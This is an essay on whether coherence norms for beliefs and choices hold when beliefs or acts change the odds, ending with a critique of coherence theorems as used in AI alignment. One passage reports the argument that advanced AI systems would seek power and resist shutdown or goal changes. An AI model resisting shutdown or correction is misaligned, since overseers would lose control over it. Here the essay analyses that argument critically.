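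Heitzig removes the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities, according to a rule fixed in advance. If readers adopt the set, or any narrower part of it, as their own estimate, the resulting chance must still lie within the set. The system reports the smallest set that meets a precise version of this condition. In the newspaper example, suppose the chance of a run would be 30 percent without any forecast. If readers react in a suitably regular way, the system reports the interval from 10 to 30 percent, because repeatedly correcting a forecast of 30 percent leads down to the fixed point at 10. The interval leaves out the fixed points at 60 and 90 percent, though a variant of the method includes every fixed point. To compute either set, the system must estimate how people would react to every set it might report, including sets that nobody has ever published.

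## Must beliefs obey the probability axioms when believing changes the facts?

A forecaster can avoid influencing her readers by keeping her forecast to herself, but even a private belief can affect events. Someone may fail to do a handstand because she doubts that she can. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Most of them think credences should obey the axioms of probability. The axioms require that no credence is negative, that a logical truth gets 1, and that if two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent. For example, a coherent person who is 30 percent confident of rain is 70 percent confident that it will stay dry.

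The two standard arguments for coherence are that incoherent beliefs can lead an agent to lose money on bets and that they are less accurate than they could be. Each argument assumes that something stays fixed, though a belief or a bet might change it.

### Losing money and losing accuracy

In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) imagine a forecaster, Bojan, who has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. He thinks credences needn't add up to 1 when the evidence is patchy.

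According to the Dutch book argument, these credences would lead Bojan to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain regards 40 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. Bojan would sell that bet for 40 cents and a bet on no rain for another 40. He would collect 80 cents but pay out $1, because exactly one of the bets will win. (If his credences added up to more than 1, he would lose money by buying both bets.) If a person's credences are coherent, no set of bets that are fair by those credences loses money in every possible world.

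The accuracy argument does not involve money. As Pettigrew (2015) presents it, it begins with the claim that only accuracy makes a credence epistemically valuable, so a credence in a truth is better the higher it is. Joyce and Weatherson measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, averaged over the claims. Whether or not it rains, one of Bojan's credences is off by 0.6 and the other by 0.4, so his inaccuracy is (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.25 in both cases.

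Joyce (2009) shows more generally that, under a range of reasonable accuracy measures, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible world. For two opposite claims and the Brier score, this can be seen on a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the line between them. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings you closer to both ends, which improves the Brier score whether or not it rains.

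To see what this holds fixed, write I(c, w) for the inaccuracy of credences c in world w. For any incoherent c, the theorem provides a coherent c* such that

I(c*, w) < I(c, w) for every w.

Both sides of the inequality use the same world, w. This is not a problem for rain, because Bojan's credences don't affect whether it rains. But if the truth depends on his credences, changing from c to c* may also change w, and he can no longer use the inequality to work out whether he would gain by changing.

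The Dutch book argument also adds up wins and losses one world at a time, and it assumes that placing a bet doesn't change what that bet or any other is worth.

### When incoherence is more accurate

In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), Michael Caie argued that violating the axioms is sometimes rational because it can bring a person closer to the truth. His preferred examples are self-referential, but the argument also works when a belief causes an event. In Carr's version, from "Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief", a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that she will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she'll manage it is at most 0.5.

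H is the claim that she'll manage it. This case is the same as version C of the bank example, except that it has a credence instead of a published forecast and differs in what happens at exactly one half. The table gives the student's inaccuracy for some of her options.

| Credence in H | Credence in not-H | Coherent? | Does she manage it? | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
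| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes | No | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No | Yes | 0.125 |

The incoherent credences in the last row are the most accurate available. If her credence in H is at most 0.5, H is true, so her most accurate credences are 0.5 in H and 0 in not-H, which give an inaccuracy of 0.125. If her credence in H is above 0.5, H is false and her inaccuracy is always more than 0.125. Coherent credences always have an inaccuracy of at least 0.25.

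Joyce's theorem still applies to the pair (0.5, 0). The coherent pair (0.75, 0.25) is more accurate in both worlds. Its inaccuracy is 0.06 against 0.125 if H is true, and 0.56 against 0.625 if H is false. But as Carr notes, the coherent pair is better only as long as the student doesn't adopt it. If she raised her credence in H to 0.75, she would fail at the handstand, and her inaccuracy would be 0.56 rather than 0.06.

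### The garden of epistemic imps

Hilary Greaves's "Epistemic Decision Theory", also from 2013, describes a case in which a person becomes more accurate overall by denying what she can plainly see. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If x is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2.

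If Emily believes there is a child in front of her, as she sees, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, so her squared errors add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can persuade herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will. She is then completely wrong about one claim and exactly right about ten, so her squared errors add up to 1.

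Intermediate credences follow the same pattern. If she matches her credences about the ten children to their chances, her expected total is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²,

which rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1. Every bit of doubt about the child in front of her improves her total. The number of children matters, though. With four in the summerhouse, every value of x would give the same total, and with fewer she would do best to believe her eyes.

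Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe. She thinks any plausible theory that derives rational belief from accuracy will imply that Emily should take it, though taking it seems irrational.

In Carr's main example, which resembles another of Greaves's cases, accuracy and evidence support different credences, though the example doesn't threaten the axioms. The student's chance of managing the handstand equals her credence that she will, so f(p) = p. Certainty of either success or failure would be perfectly accurate, while a credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25. Greaves accepts that only certainty is rational in such a case. Carr disagrees, because the teacher's information favours neither success nor failure. It would be odd if the evidence supported complete confidence in either one but nothing in between. The student might also have good evidence from her past behaviour that she is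 the sort of person who will be unsure.

Measuring a credence's distance from the objective chance instead of from the truth does not always avoid the conflict. Every credence in Carr's example would then be perfect. But suppose that any credence the student adopts makes the chance differ from it by 0.5, except that a credence of 0.79 makes the chance 0.79. By this measure, she should adopt 0.79, although her evidence gives her no reason to do so.

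### Counting all of Emily's beliefs

Joyce and Weatherson reply that the bribe looks attractive only because Greaves counts eleven of Emily's beliefs and ignores the rest. Her credences about the individual children also commit her to credences in claims that combine them, such as the claim that the child on the grass is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily refuses the bribe, her credence in this claim is 0.5, which matches its chance. If she takes the bribe, the claim is certain to be true, but her credence in it is 0.

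There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which of the eleven children are outside. If Emily takes the bribe, she becomes certain of a false one. She is right about half of all the claims that can be built from these descriptions and completely wrong about the other half. Her average inaccuracy is 0.5, the worst possible for a coherent person. If she refuses, it is just under 0.25. So she should refuse the bribe even if accuracy is all that matters.

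An everyday example suggests that they are right to count the combinations. Ankita forecasts a storm, with a 75 percent chance that it comes on Wednesday and 25 percent on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, Ankita's squared errors add up to 1.125 and Bojan's to 1, so Bojan scores better even though only Ankita forecast a storm.

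Joyce and Weatherson don't claim to have dealt with every bribe. Suppose Ankita knows that one claim has a 90 percent chance of being true and another, independent claim has a 50 percent chance. If she raises her credence in the first from 0.9 to 0.91, the second becomes certain to be true. Even counting all combinations of the two claims, her expected inaccuracy falls from about 0.15 to 0.05. Their method doesn't help with Caie's case either, because the only other claims that can be built from H and not-H are a logical truth and a contradiction, and the student can be exactly right about both whatever else she believes.

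Someone who rules out all trade-offs between beliefs can reject all such bribes, but can't use the accuracy argument for the axioms. Selim Berker defends a principle of this kind, on which a gain in accuracy on one claim can never justify a loss on another. Joyce and Weatherson point out that it would also protect Bojan from the accuracy argument. When he moves from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5, his credence in the false claim becomes less accurate, and only his total accuracy improves.

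### Judging the belief or the act of adopting it

James Joyce responded to cases like Caie's in a 2013 talk, which Carr describes. He distinguishes adopting a set of credences from having them. Adopting them may be good because of its effects, even though the resulting state is defective. He compares adopting such credences to taking a pill that makes you choose irrationally later, where a predictor rewards people disposed to choose that way. Taking the pill can be sensible even though the later choice is still irrational.

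One way to test a belief state is to ask whether it is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the person is in it. If Emily has taken the bribe, she can see that a higher credence in the child before her would be more accurate, so the bribed state isn't ratifiable, whereas believing her eyes is. When f(p) = p, every credence is ratifiable, because each one matches the chance it produces.

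In Caie's case, no credence in H is ratifiable if the student knows her own credence. If it is at most 0.5, she can infer that H is true and that a credence of 1 would be better. If it is above 0.5, she can infer that a credence of 0 would be better. So ratifiability rules out every coherent alternative as well as the incoherent pair.

The student can avoid this problem by being unsure what her own credence is. Suppose her credence in H is 0.5, and she is only 50 percent confident that her credence in H is at most 0.5. These credences are coherent, and they give her no reason to change them, because she doesn't know whether her credence in H is above 0.5. Carr thinks this kind of doubt can be rational, since people do make mistakes about what they believe. But if only accuracy matters, the student should always be certain of her actual credence, because that would give her an extra true belief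 without making her other beliefs less accurate.

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, develop the distinction between acts and states into a general theory. Actions are good when they make the world fit our desires, while beliefs are good when they fit the world, however it came to be that way. Konek and Levinstein illustrate the difference with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a man shopping from a list and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, his mistake is in what he bought. If the detective records butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes.

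Konek and Levinstein think rationality concerns states rather than acts. If Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe may be the best way to get it. Yet she would be irrational to be in the resulting state, because she would know that different credences fit the garden better. Konek and Levinstein note that early accuracy arguments assumed that the facts do not depend on which credences a person adopts. Their own theory allows credences to influence the facts, but does not count that influence in the credences' favor.

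They say their treatment extends to Caie's case. It rules out the incoherent pair, since (0.75, 0.25) fits both possible worlds better. But it doesn't give the student a stable alternative, because the credence that fits best keeps switching between 0 and 1, as the retrained forecast does in version C.

Carr replies to Joyce that adopting a credence and having it can't always be separated as neatly as in Caie's example. When f(p) = p, a student who becomes certain of success has a credence that is both coherent and perfectly accurate. The only possible fault is in how she got there, by a change that her evidence didn't support. But someone concerned with accuracy should make that change, so Joyce would have to both approve of it and condemn it.

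Carr also asks what it means to judge a credence in worlds where nobody has it. We can compare the credence with the facts in those worlds, just as we can compare a map with a city where nobody carries it. But the result can't be the accuracy a person should expect from her own beliefs. Suppose the student starts with a credence of 0.5 in H. The standard formula averages the inaccuracy of a credence of 1 over the worlds where H is true and the worlds where H is false, which gives 0.5. Yet she knows that if she adopted a credence of 1, its inaccuracy would be 0.

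The standard formula can also rank uncertainty about one's own credences above certainty. Let A be the claim that the student's credence in H tomorrow will be 0.7, and suppose she now gives A a probability of 0.5. A credence of 0.5 in A then has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a credence of 0 or 1 has 0.5. But whatever her credence in H turns out to be, certainty that it has that value would have zero error.

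Carr nevertheless prefers rules that judge credences in all worlds, because they preserve coherence and seem to agree with the evidence. But this choice gives up the explanation of why anyone should follow the rules. Joyce argued that there must be something wrong with credences that are bound to score poorly. That reasoning applies at least as well to a student whose credences are bound to be less accurate than others she could have adopted.

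### Accepting the consequences

In later work, Richard Pettigrew takes the other side and develops in detail the view that credences should be judged by the accuracy they would have if the person held them. This view compares I(c*, w*) with I(c, w), where w* is the world that would be actual if the person held c*, and w is the world that would be actual if the person held c.

The aim of having accurate beliefs then makes sense again, but it no longer supports the axioms in every case. The student in Caie's case should adopt the incoherent pair, because 0.125 is a better score than 0.25. When f(p) = p, she should be certain one way or the other. Emily should take the bribe if only the eleven claims count, and refuse it if all the combinations do.

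A defender of this view can explain why its advice sounds wrong. Following the evidence is normally the best way to have accurate beliefs, and people learn to criticise anyone who ignores it, but the examples are built so that following it is no longer the best way. This explanation seems weaker to me for Carr's student, who has no evidence to ignore and still doesn't seem irrational for being unsure.

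### When a bet changes the odds

Bets can influence events too. Suppose a bank has a 20 percent chance of failing this month if nobody bets on it. A large public bet on failure would frighten depositors and raise the chance to 60 percent, while a large public bet on survival would reassure them and lower it to 10 percent. An investor who knows all this has credences of 0.2 in failure and 0.8 in survival, so she is coherent.

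She would still pay up to 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 on failure, because buying it makes failure 60 percent likely. By the same reasoning, she would pay up to 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 on survival. The two prices add up to $1.50, although the bets together pay exactly $1.

A bookmaker who tried to sell her both bets at those prices would fail. Once she has bought the bet on failure, it is worth 60 cents to her. Adding the bet on survival would guarantee her $1, so she would pay at most 40 cents more. Her prices looked incoherent only because she set each one assuming she would hold a different set of bets.

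The Dutch book argument can allow for this by holding fixed which bets people have placed. Given the bet on failure, the investor's credences are 0.6 in failure and 0.4 in survival. Given the bet on survival, they are 0.1 and 0.9. Each pair adds up to 1, as the axioms require. If nobody places a large public bet, her credences are 0.2 and 0.8, but the bookmaker can test these only with a bet too small or too secret for depositors to notice.

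The philosopher Briggs suggests a more radical change, which is to count a bet as won if its claim is true, even if nobody placed the bet. Carr compares this to judging credences in worlds where nobody holds them. Imaginary bets can't frighten depositors, so they can test the investor's original credences directly. However, nobody loses money on them, so the argument can no longer appeal to the harm of a sure loss.

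A bet can change what a person knows even when it doesn't affect the event. Suppose the student who is unsure of her credence in H knows that she always bets according to her credences. When she notices that 50 cents seems a fair price for a bet on H, she learns that her credence is 0.5. She can then infer that H is true, and the price no longer seems fair. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, find a similar problem in the debate over Reflection, the principle that people's credences should match their estimates of their own future credences. Whether a Dutch book argument supports Reflection depends on whether people who are unsure of their credences are known to act on them reliably.

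### How much of each argument survives

Only one half of the Dutch book argument needs the facts to be independent of what a person believes. The other half, that incoherent prices guarantee a loss, holds even when beliefs influence the facts. The student with credences of 0.5 in H and 0 in not-H would sell a $1 bet on H for 50 cents and give away a $1 bet on not-H. She must pay $1 on one of the bets, so she loses 50 cents however her credence affects the handstand.

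The other half, that coherence protects people from a sure loss, fails against a bookmaker who knows the student's credences and the teacher's rule. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in each claim. H is then true, so he buys a $1 bet on H from her for 50 cents and sells her a $1 bet on not-H for 50 cents. She loses $1, and she would lose more with any other coherent credences. This isn't a Dutch book in the usual sense, because the same bets would have made her money in a world where H is false. But she couldn't have had these credences in that world. The incoherent student loses only half as much to this bookmaker as the best coherent student does, and she is also only half as inaccurate.

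The accuracy argument depends more heavily on fixed facts, because without them it can't even show that incoherence is a flaw. Carr (2019) concludes that the argument supports the axioms only if credences aren't judged by the consequences of holding them. If credences are judged instead by how well they describe a world, incoherent ones are still always worse than some coherent ones. But the argument then needs a new reason to care about that comparison when it leads people away from accurate beliefs.

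In the Dutch book argument, an incoherent agent still faces a sure loss if the bets are fixed in advance, but this gives only a practical reason to be coherent. Many philosophers turned to accuracy because they wanted a reason unrelated to money. Carr suspects that the rules behind the accuracy argument are really about following the evidence, though how and why they would be remains an open question.

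## Must choices maximise expected utility when acts change the odds?

Dutch book arguments concern an agent's beliefs. Writers on AI alignment have relied more on a broader claim about choices, which is that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Stephen Omohundro made the claim in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky later compared the theorems behind it to many spotlights pointing at one mathematical structure.

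Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes the usual argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems will end up maximising the expected utility of something, because they won't choose a strategy when another is better by their own standards. On this argument, such systems would probably seek power and resources, and resist people who tried to shut them down or change their goals.

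Several results support the claim that choices must maximise expected utility. Some of them assume act-state independence, which means that the probabilities of the states of the world do not depend on which act the agent chooses.

### The student's mistake

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 8 to her, failing is worth 0, and a free evening adds 2 whether she passes or fails.

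| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 8 | 0 |
| She doesn't study | 10 | 2 |

She notices that she is better off by 2 if she doesn't study, whether she passes or fails. In decision theory, this means that not studying dominates studying, so she stays in bed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons like this, and notes that she ignores how studying affects her chance of passing. Suppose the chance is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Then studying is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6.

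Her reasoning would be fine if her chance of passing were the same number p whether or not she studied. Studying would then be worth 8p and not studying 8p + 2, so not studying would be better whatever p is. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example to teach the rule that the states along the top of such a table must be independent of the acts down the side.

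### Where each result needs independence

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (the economist who doubted public forecasts) published their theorem in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options with known chances of known prizes. An agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
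- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

The gambles also let us measure how strong preferences are. If someone is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their utility scale.

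This theorem doesn't need act-state independence, because it has no states. Studying is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of 8, and not studying is a different lottery. Despite its name, the Independence axiom has nothing to do with whether acts change the odds. The theorem is about how to choose between lotteries, and it can't be used to work out which lottery an act amounts to. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* observes that online discussions often confuse these two questions.

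In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem, in which nobody supplies the probabilities. He derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences between acts. An act f, in his set-up, is a function that assigns an outcome f(s) to each state s, and its expected utility is

U(f) = the sum over states s of u(f(s)) × P(s).

P(s) does not depend on the act, so every act is evaluated with the same probabilities, much as every policy in a Markov decision process has the same T(s, a). This assumption is not among Savage's six main axioms because his definition of an act already includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes his states as features of the world that the agent "has no control over".

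The assumption matters most for Savage's second axiom, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome shouldn't change which act the agent prefers. Suppose the student's free evening is worth 2 if she fails but nothing if she passes. Passing is worth 8 whether or not she studies, so studying is worth 7.2 and not studying 3.2. If passing were worth only 1, studying would be worth 0.9 and not studying 1.8. She would sensibly stop studying, since a pass would no longer be worth the effort. But only the shared outcome has changed, so her change of preference violates the sure-thing principle.

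Savage's method of inferring beliefs from preferences also fails if acts change the odds. On his definition, an agent thinks E more likely than F if it would rather stake a prize on E. Suppose the investor whose public bets change a bank's chance of failure now faces a 70 percent chance of failure if she bets on it and a 40 percent chance otherwise. She would rather stake the prize on failure, which would win 70 percent of the time, than on survival, which would win 60 percent of the time. Savage's definition would therefore imply that she thinks failure is more likely, but she actually thinks survival is.

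Neither theorem involves exploitation. That part of the claim comes from money-pump arguments, which are meant to show why an agent should obey the axioms. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If it starts with A, it will swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, paying a little each time. It then has A again, but less money. This involves no chance event, so the argument doesn't need to assume act-state independence. Some money pumps, particularly those that defend the Independence axiom, include a chance event partway through, such as a coin toss. They have to assume that accepting a trade doesn't change the odds of the toss.

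The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to the alignment claim. In this theorem, one policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In a finite problem, a policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Conversely, if every state has a positive probability, no policy dominates one that maximises expected utility.

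As in the accuracy argument for the probability axioms, each comparison uses the same state on both sides, so the set-up assumes act-state independence. If the states are "pass" and "fail", not studying dominates studying. By the theorem, studying can't maximise expected utility for any positive probabilities of passing and failing, yet it is worth twice as much as not studying.

| Result | Subject | Act-state independence |
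|---|---|---|
| von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries with known odds | Not needed |
| Savage | Acts with unknown odds | Part of the set-up |
| Money pump with certain trades | Cycles of preference | Not needed |
| Money pump with a chance event | Mainly the Independence axiom | Assumed for that event |
| Wald | Policies compared state by state | Part of the set-up |

No result in the table has it as an axiom, so someone who checked only the lists of axioms would not find it.

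### Making probabilities depend on the act

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the assumption in 1965 by dropping the distinction between acts and states. In his theory both are propositions, such as "I study" and "I pass". The agent has a probability for each and also a desirability, which measures how good it would be for the proposition to be true. If a proposition A can come true in several ways, A₁, A₂ and so on, then

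Des(A) = the sum of Des(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ given A).

The probabilities are now conditional on the act, which lets the student describe her problem as she sees it. She may pass or fail if she studies, so the desirability of "I study" is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2.

Jeffrey's theory replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom called Averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, the prospect that one or the other is true can't be better than both or worse than both. For example, a holiday in either Bangkok or Cardiff can't be a better prospect than both a holiday in Bangkok and a holiday in Cardiff. Averaging is reasonable even if acts change the odds.

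The drawback is that preferences no longer reveal what the agent believes. Under the corresponding theorem, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s, several pairs of probability and desirability can fit the same preferences. For example, a farmer who hopes for rain might think rain and dry weather equally likely, and value them at 1 and −1. Or she might think rain has a 75 percent chance, and value rain at 2/3 and dry weather at −2. In both cases, probability times desirability is 0.5 for rain and −0.5 for dry weather. If her more detailed beliefs and values are adjusted in the same way, all her preferences stay the same, so an observer who knew them all still couldn't tell whether she expected rain.

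Economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, perhaps because it allows for beliefs that behaviour can't reveal, and they tend to distrust talk of such beliefs. James Joyce thinks the theory is right to allow for them, because reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be enough to settle a person's beliefs. He would settle them by adding separate axioms about which propositions she considers more likely. Richard Bradley showed that adding "if" statements to the things an agent has preferences about also makes the probabilities unique.

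*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* recommends Jeffrey's framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can have beliefs about its own future acts. It also doesn't have to rank acts it considers impossible, whereas Savage's theorem requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

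### Making the states describe influence

The other repair keeps Savage's formula but changes the states. Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit. "She lives to 80" is a poor choice of state, since smoking affects it. How her body would respond to smoking is a better one, because quitting doesn't change that.

The student can likewise replace "pass" and "fail" with hypotheses about what each act would lead to. These probabilities are consistent with her chances of 0.9 and 0.2:

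| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 0.2 | 8 | 10 |
| She would pass only if she studied | 0.7 | 8 | 2 |
| She would pass only if she didn't study | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| She would fail either way | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

The expected values are again 7.2 and 3.6. Studying is now better by 6 under the second hypothesis, so it is no longer dominated, and Wald's theorem no longer counts against it.

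A forecaster can do the same with reaction functions. If she isn't sure whether depositors behave as in version A or version B of the bank example, she can treat the versions as her states, because her forecast changes the chance of failure but not which version is true. This works only if depositors respond to the number she publishes and not to her general way of choosing numbers. If they respond to both, each hypothesis has to describe how they respond to her whole policy.

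The list of hypotheses can become very long. Two acts and two results give four hypotheses, but ten acts and three results give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Savage's theorem still requires preferences over impossible acts, such as one that lets a student pass who would fail either way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious difficulty. Savage wanted to derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but his theorem needs some of those beliefs as an input. To choose suitable states, someone must already know which things the agent believes to be independent of its acts.

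### Evidence or cause?

The two repairs give the same answer for the student because studying causes her to pass, but they can give different answers when an act is a sign of a good result without causing it.

Suppose studying makes no difference to the result of this exam, which tests a talent that people have or lack from childhood. Talented students happen to be the ones who study, so 90 percent of those who study pass, and only 20 percent of those who don't. Jeffrey's formula uses the same conditional probabilities as before, and again gives 7.2 for studying and 3.6 for not studying. But because studying can't change a student's chance of passing, she would be better off by 2 if she took the evening off, whatever that chance is.

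Evidential decision theory follows Jeffrey's formula and recommends the act that would be the best news. (Its defenders can reply that a real student has other evidence of her talent, and that once she takes it into account, her decision to study tells her little more.) Causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the states are hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts, and

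EU(A) = the sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × u(K and A).

This is Savage's formula with the second repair. Robert Stalnaker had proposed a similar calculation in a letter to Lewis in 1972. It uses the probability that a result would follow if the agent did A, in place of the probability of the result given A. (Newcomb's problem, the best-known case of disagreement between the two theories, has a prediction of the agent's choice in place of talent.)

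Theorems like Savage's support both theories. Bolker proved one for evidential decision theory, and Brad Armendt proved one for causal decision theory in the 1980s. Joyce's 1999 theorem yields either theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities. So even if every advanced AI system maximised expected utility, nobody could tell from this alone whether such a system would study the night before the talent test.

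### Taking money from an expected-utility maximiser

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an agent that loses money because it maximises expected utility. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the agent would do and put $3 in each box she expected it not to buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

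If he buys a box, it contains $3 only when she predicted wrongly, so she pays out 75 cents on average and keeps 25. He would do better to buy nothing, which is the correct choice under evidential decision theory.

Under causal decision theory, the buyer should buy a box. His choice can't affect what is already in the boxes, so he uses probabilities that don't take it into account. The seller leaves at most one box empty, so the chances that each box contains money add up to at least 1, and at least one box has a chance of 1/2 or more. By his calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50. He therefore expects a profit of at least 50 cents, but once he has paid, he realises that the box is probably empty.

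A causal decision theorist might dispute the expected loss, because the two theories disagree about how to calculate expected values. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

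Whatever decision theory people follow, they do badly against someone who punishes them for following it. This case is worse because the buyer could have walked away without losing anything. Other people also profit from such situations, which gives them a reason to create them.

One defence that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is to deny that anyone can predict a causal decision theorist well enough. But the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right 51 percent of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values one of them at $1.01 or more, while she pays out 99 cents on average. People are often this predictable. By October 2020, a computer program that plays rock-paper-scissors online had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. An AI system would be even easier to predict if it always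 gave the same response to the same input and the seller had a copy of its code.

Under the original offer, the buyer could make at least 50 cents on average by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller can't predict. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing the coin, since the toss can't do better than the better box. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes if she saw one.

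A different defence is that decisions at different times can reasonably conflict. In Newcomb's problem, before the prediction, causal decision theory recommends committing to take one box; afterwards, it recommends taking both. That is easy to justify, because the agent can influence the prediction only until the predictor makes it. This reason does not apply here, because the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, before both of the buyer's decisions, and nothing that happens between Monday and Tuesday changes what he can influence.

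Some philosophers would amend causal decision theory to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows he will make it. None of the buyer's options meets this requirement. If he knew he was going to buy one box, the other would look better, and if he knew he was going to buy neither, he would think both were probably full. Another amendment requires him to follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. This saves him the 20 cents, but doesn't help if the seller makes only the single offer.

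An amendment that does work lets the buyer use more than one set of probabilities. He could consider one set on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second probably is, and judge each option by the set that is worse for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he keeps his money. In Newcomb's problem, he would still choose as causal decision theorists do.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the single offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. It also undermines the alignment claim, though they don't put it that way. The buyer who loses money has complete and transitive preferences and a single probability for everything, so he is the kind of agent Savage's theorem describes. The buyer who judges each option by its worst case avoids the loss, although he doesn't maximise expected utility for any single set of probabilities. When a choice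 is evidence about what is in the boxes, maximising expected utility protects an agent from exploitation only if the agent also uses suitable probabilities.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to the alignment claim on grounds unrelated to influence, pointing out that no theorem on the usual list shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

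Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. She can still choose, perhaps arbitrarily, but no utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give the album the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

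In a money pump for completeness, she would start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she would keep the album. He shows that this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness. It also never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can plan ahead.

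John Wentworth suggested an agent that trades only for things it strictly prefers. This agent would also keep its dollar here, but it could miss a gain. If it held the egg, it would refuse to swap it for the album, even when it could later exchange the album for the egg and a dollar.

Many readers replied to Thornley's post, and some objected mainly to the title, since theorems about coherent agents plainly exist. One of them proved a small theorem in response, showing that if nobody can pump money out of an agent, its preferences don't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that preferences without circles can still have gaps. The same critic agreed that coherence theorems alone can't show that AI is dangerous. In his view, one must also argue that AI systems will have goals, and there are plausible arguments for that which don't use these theorems.

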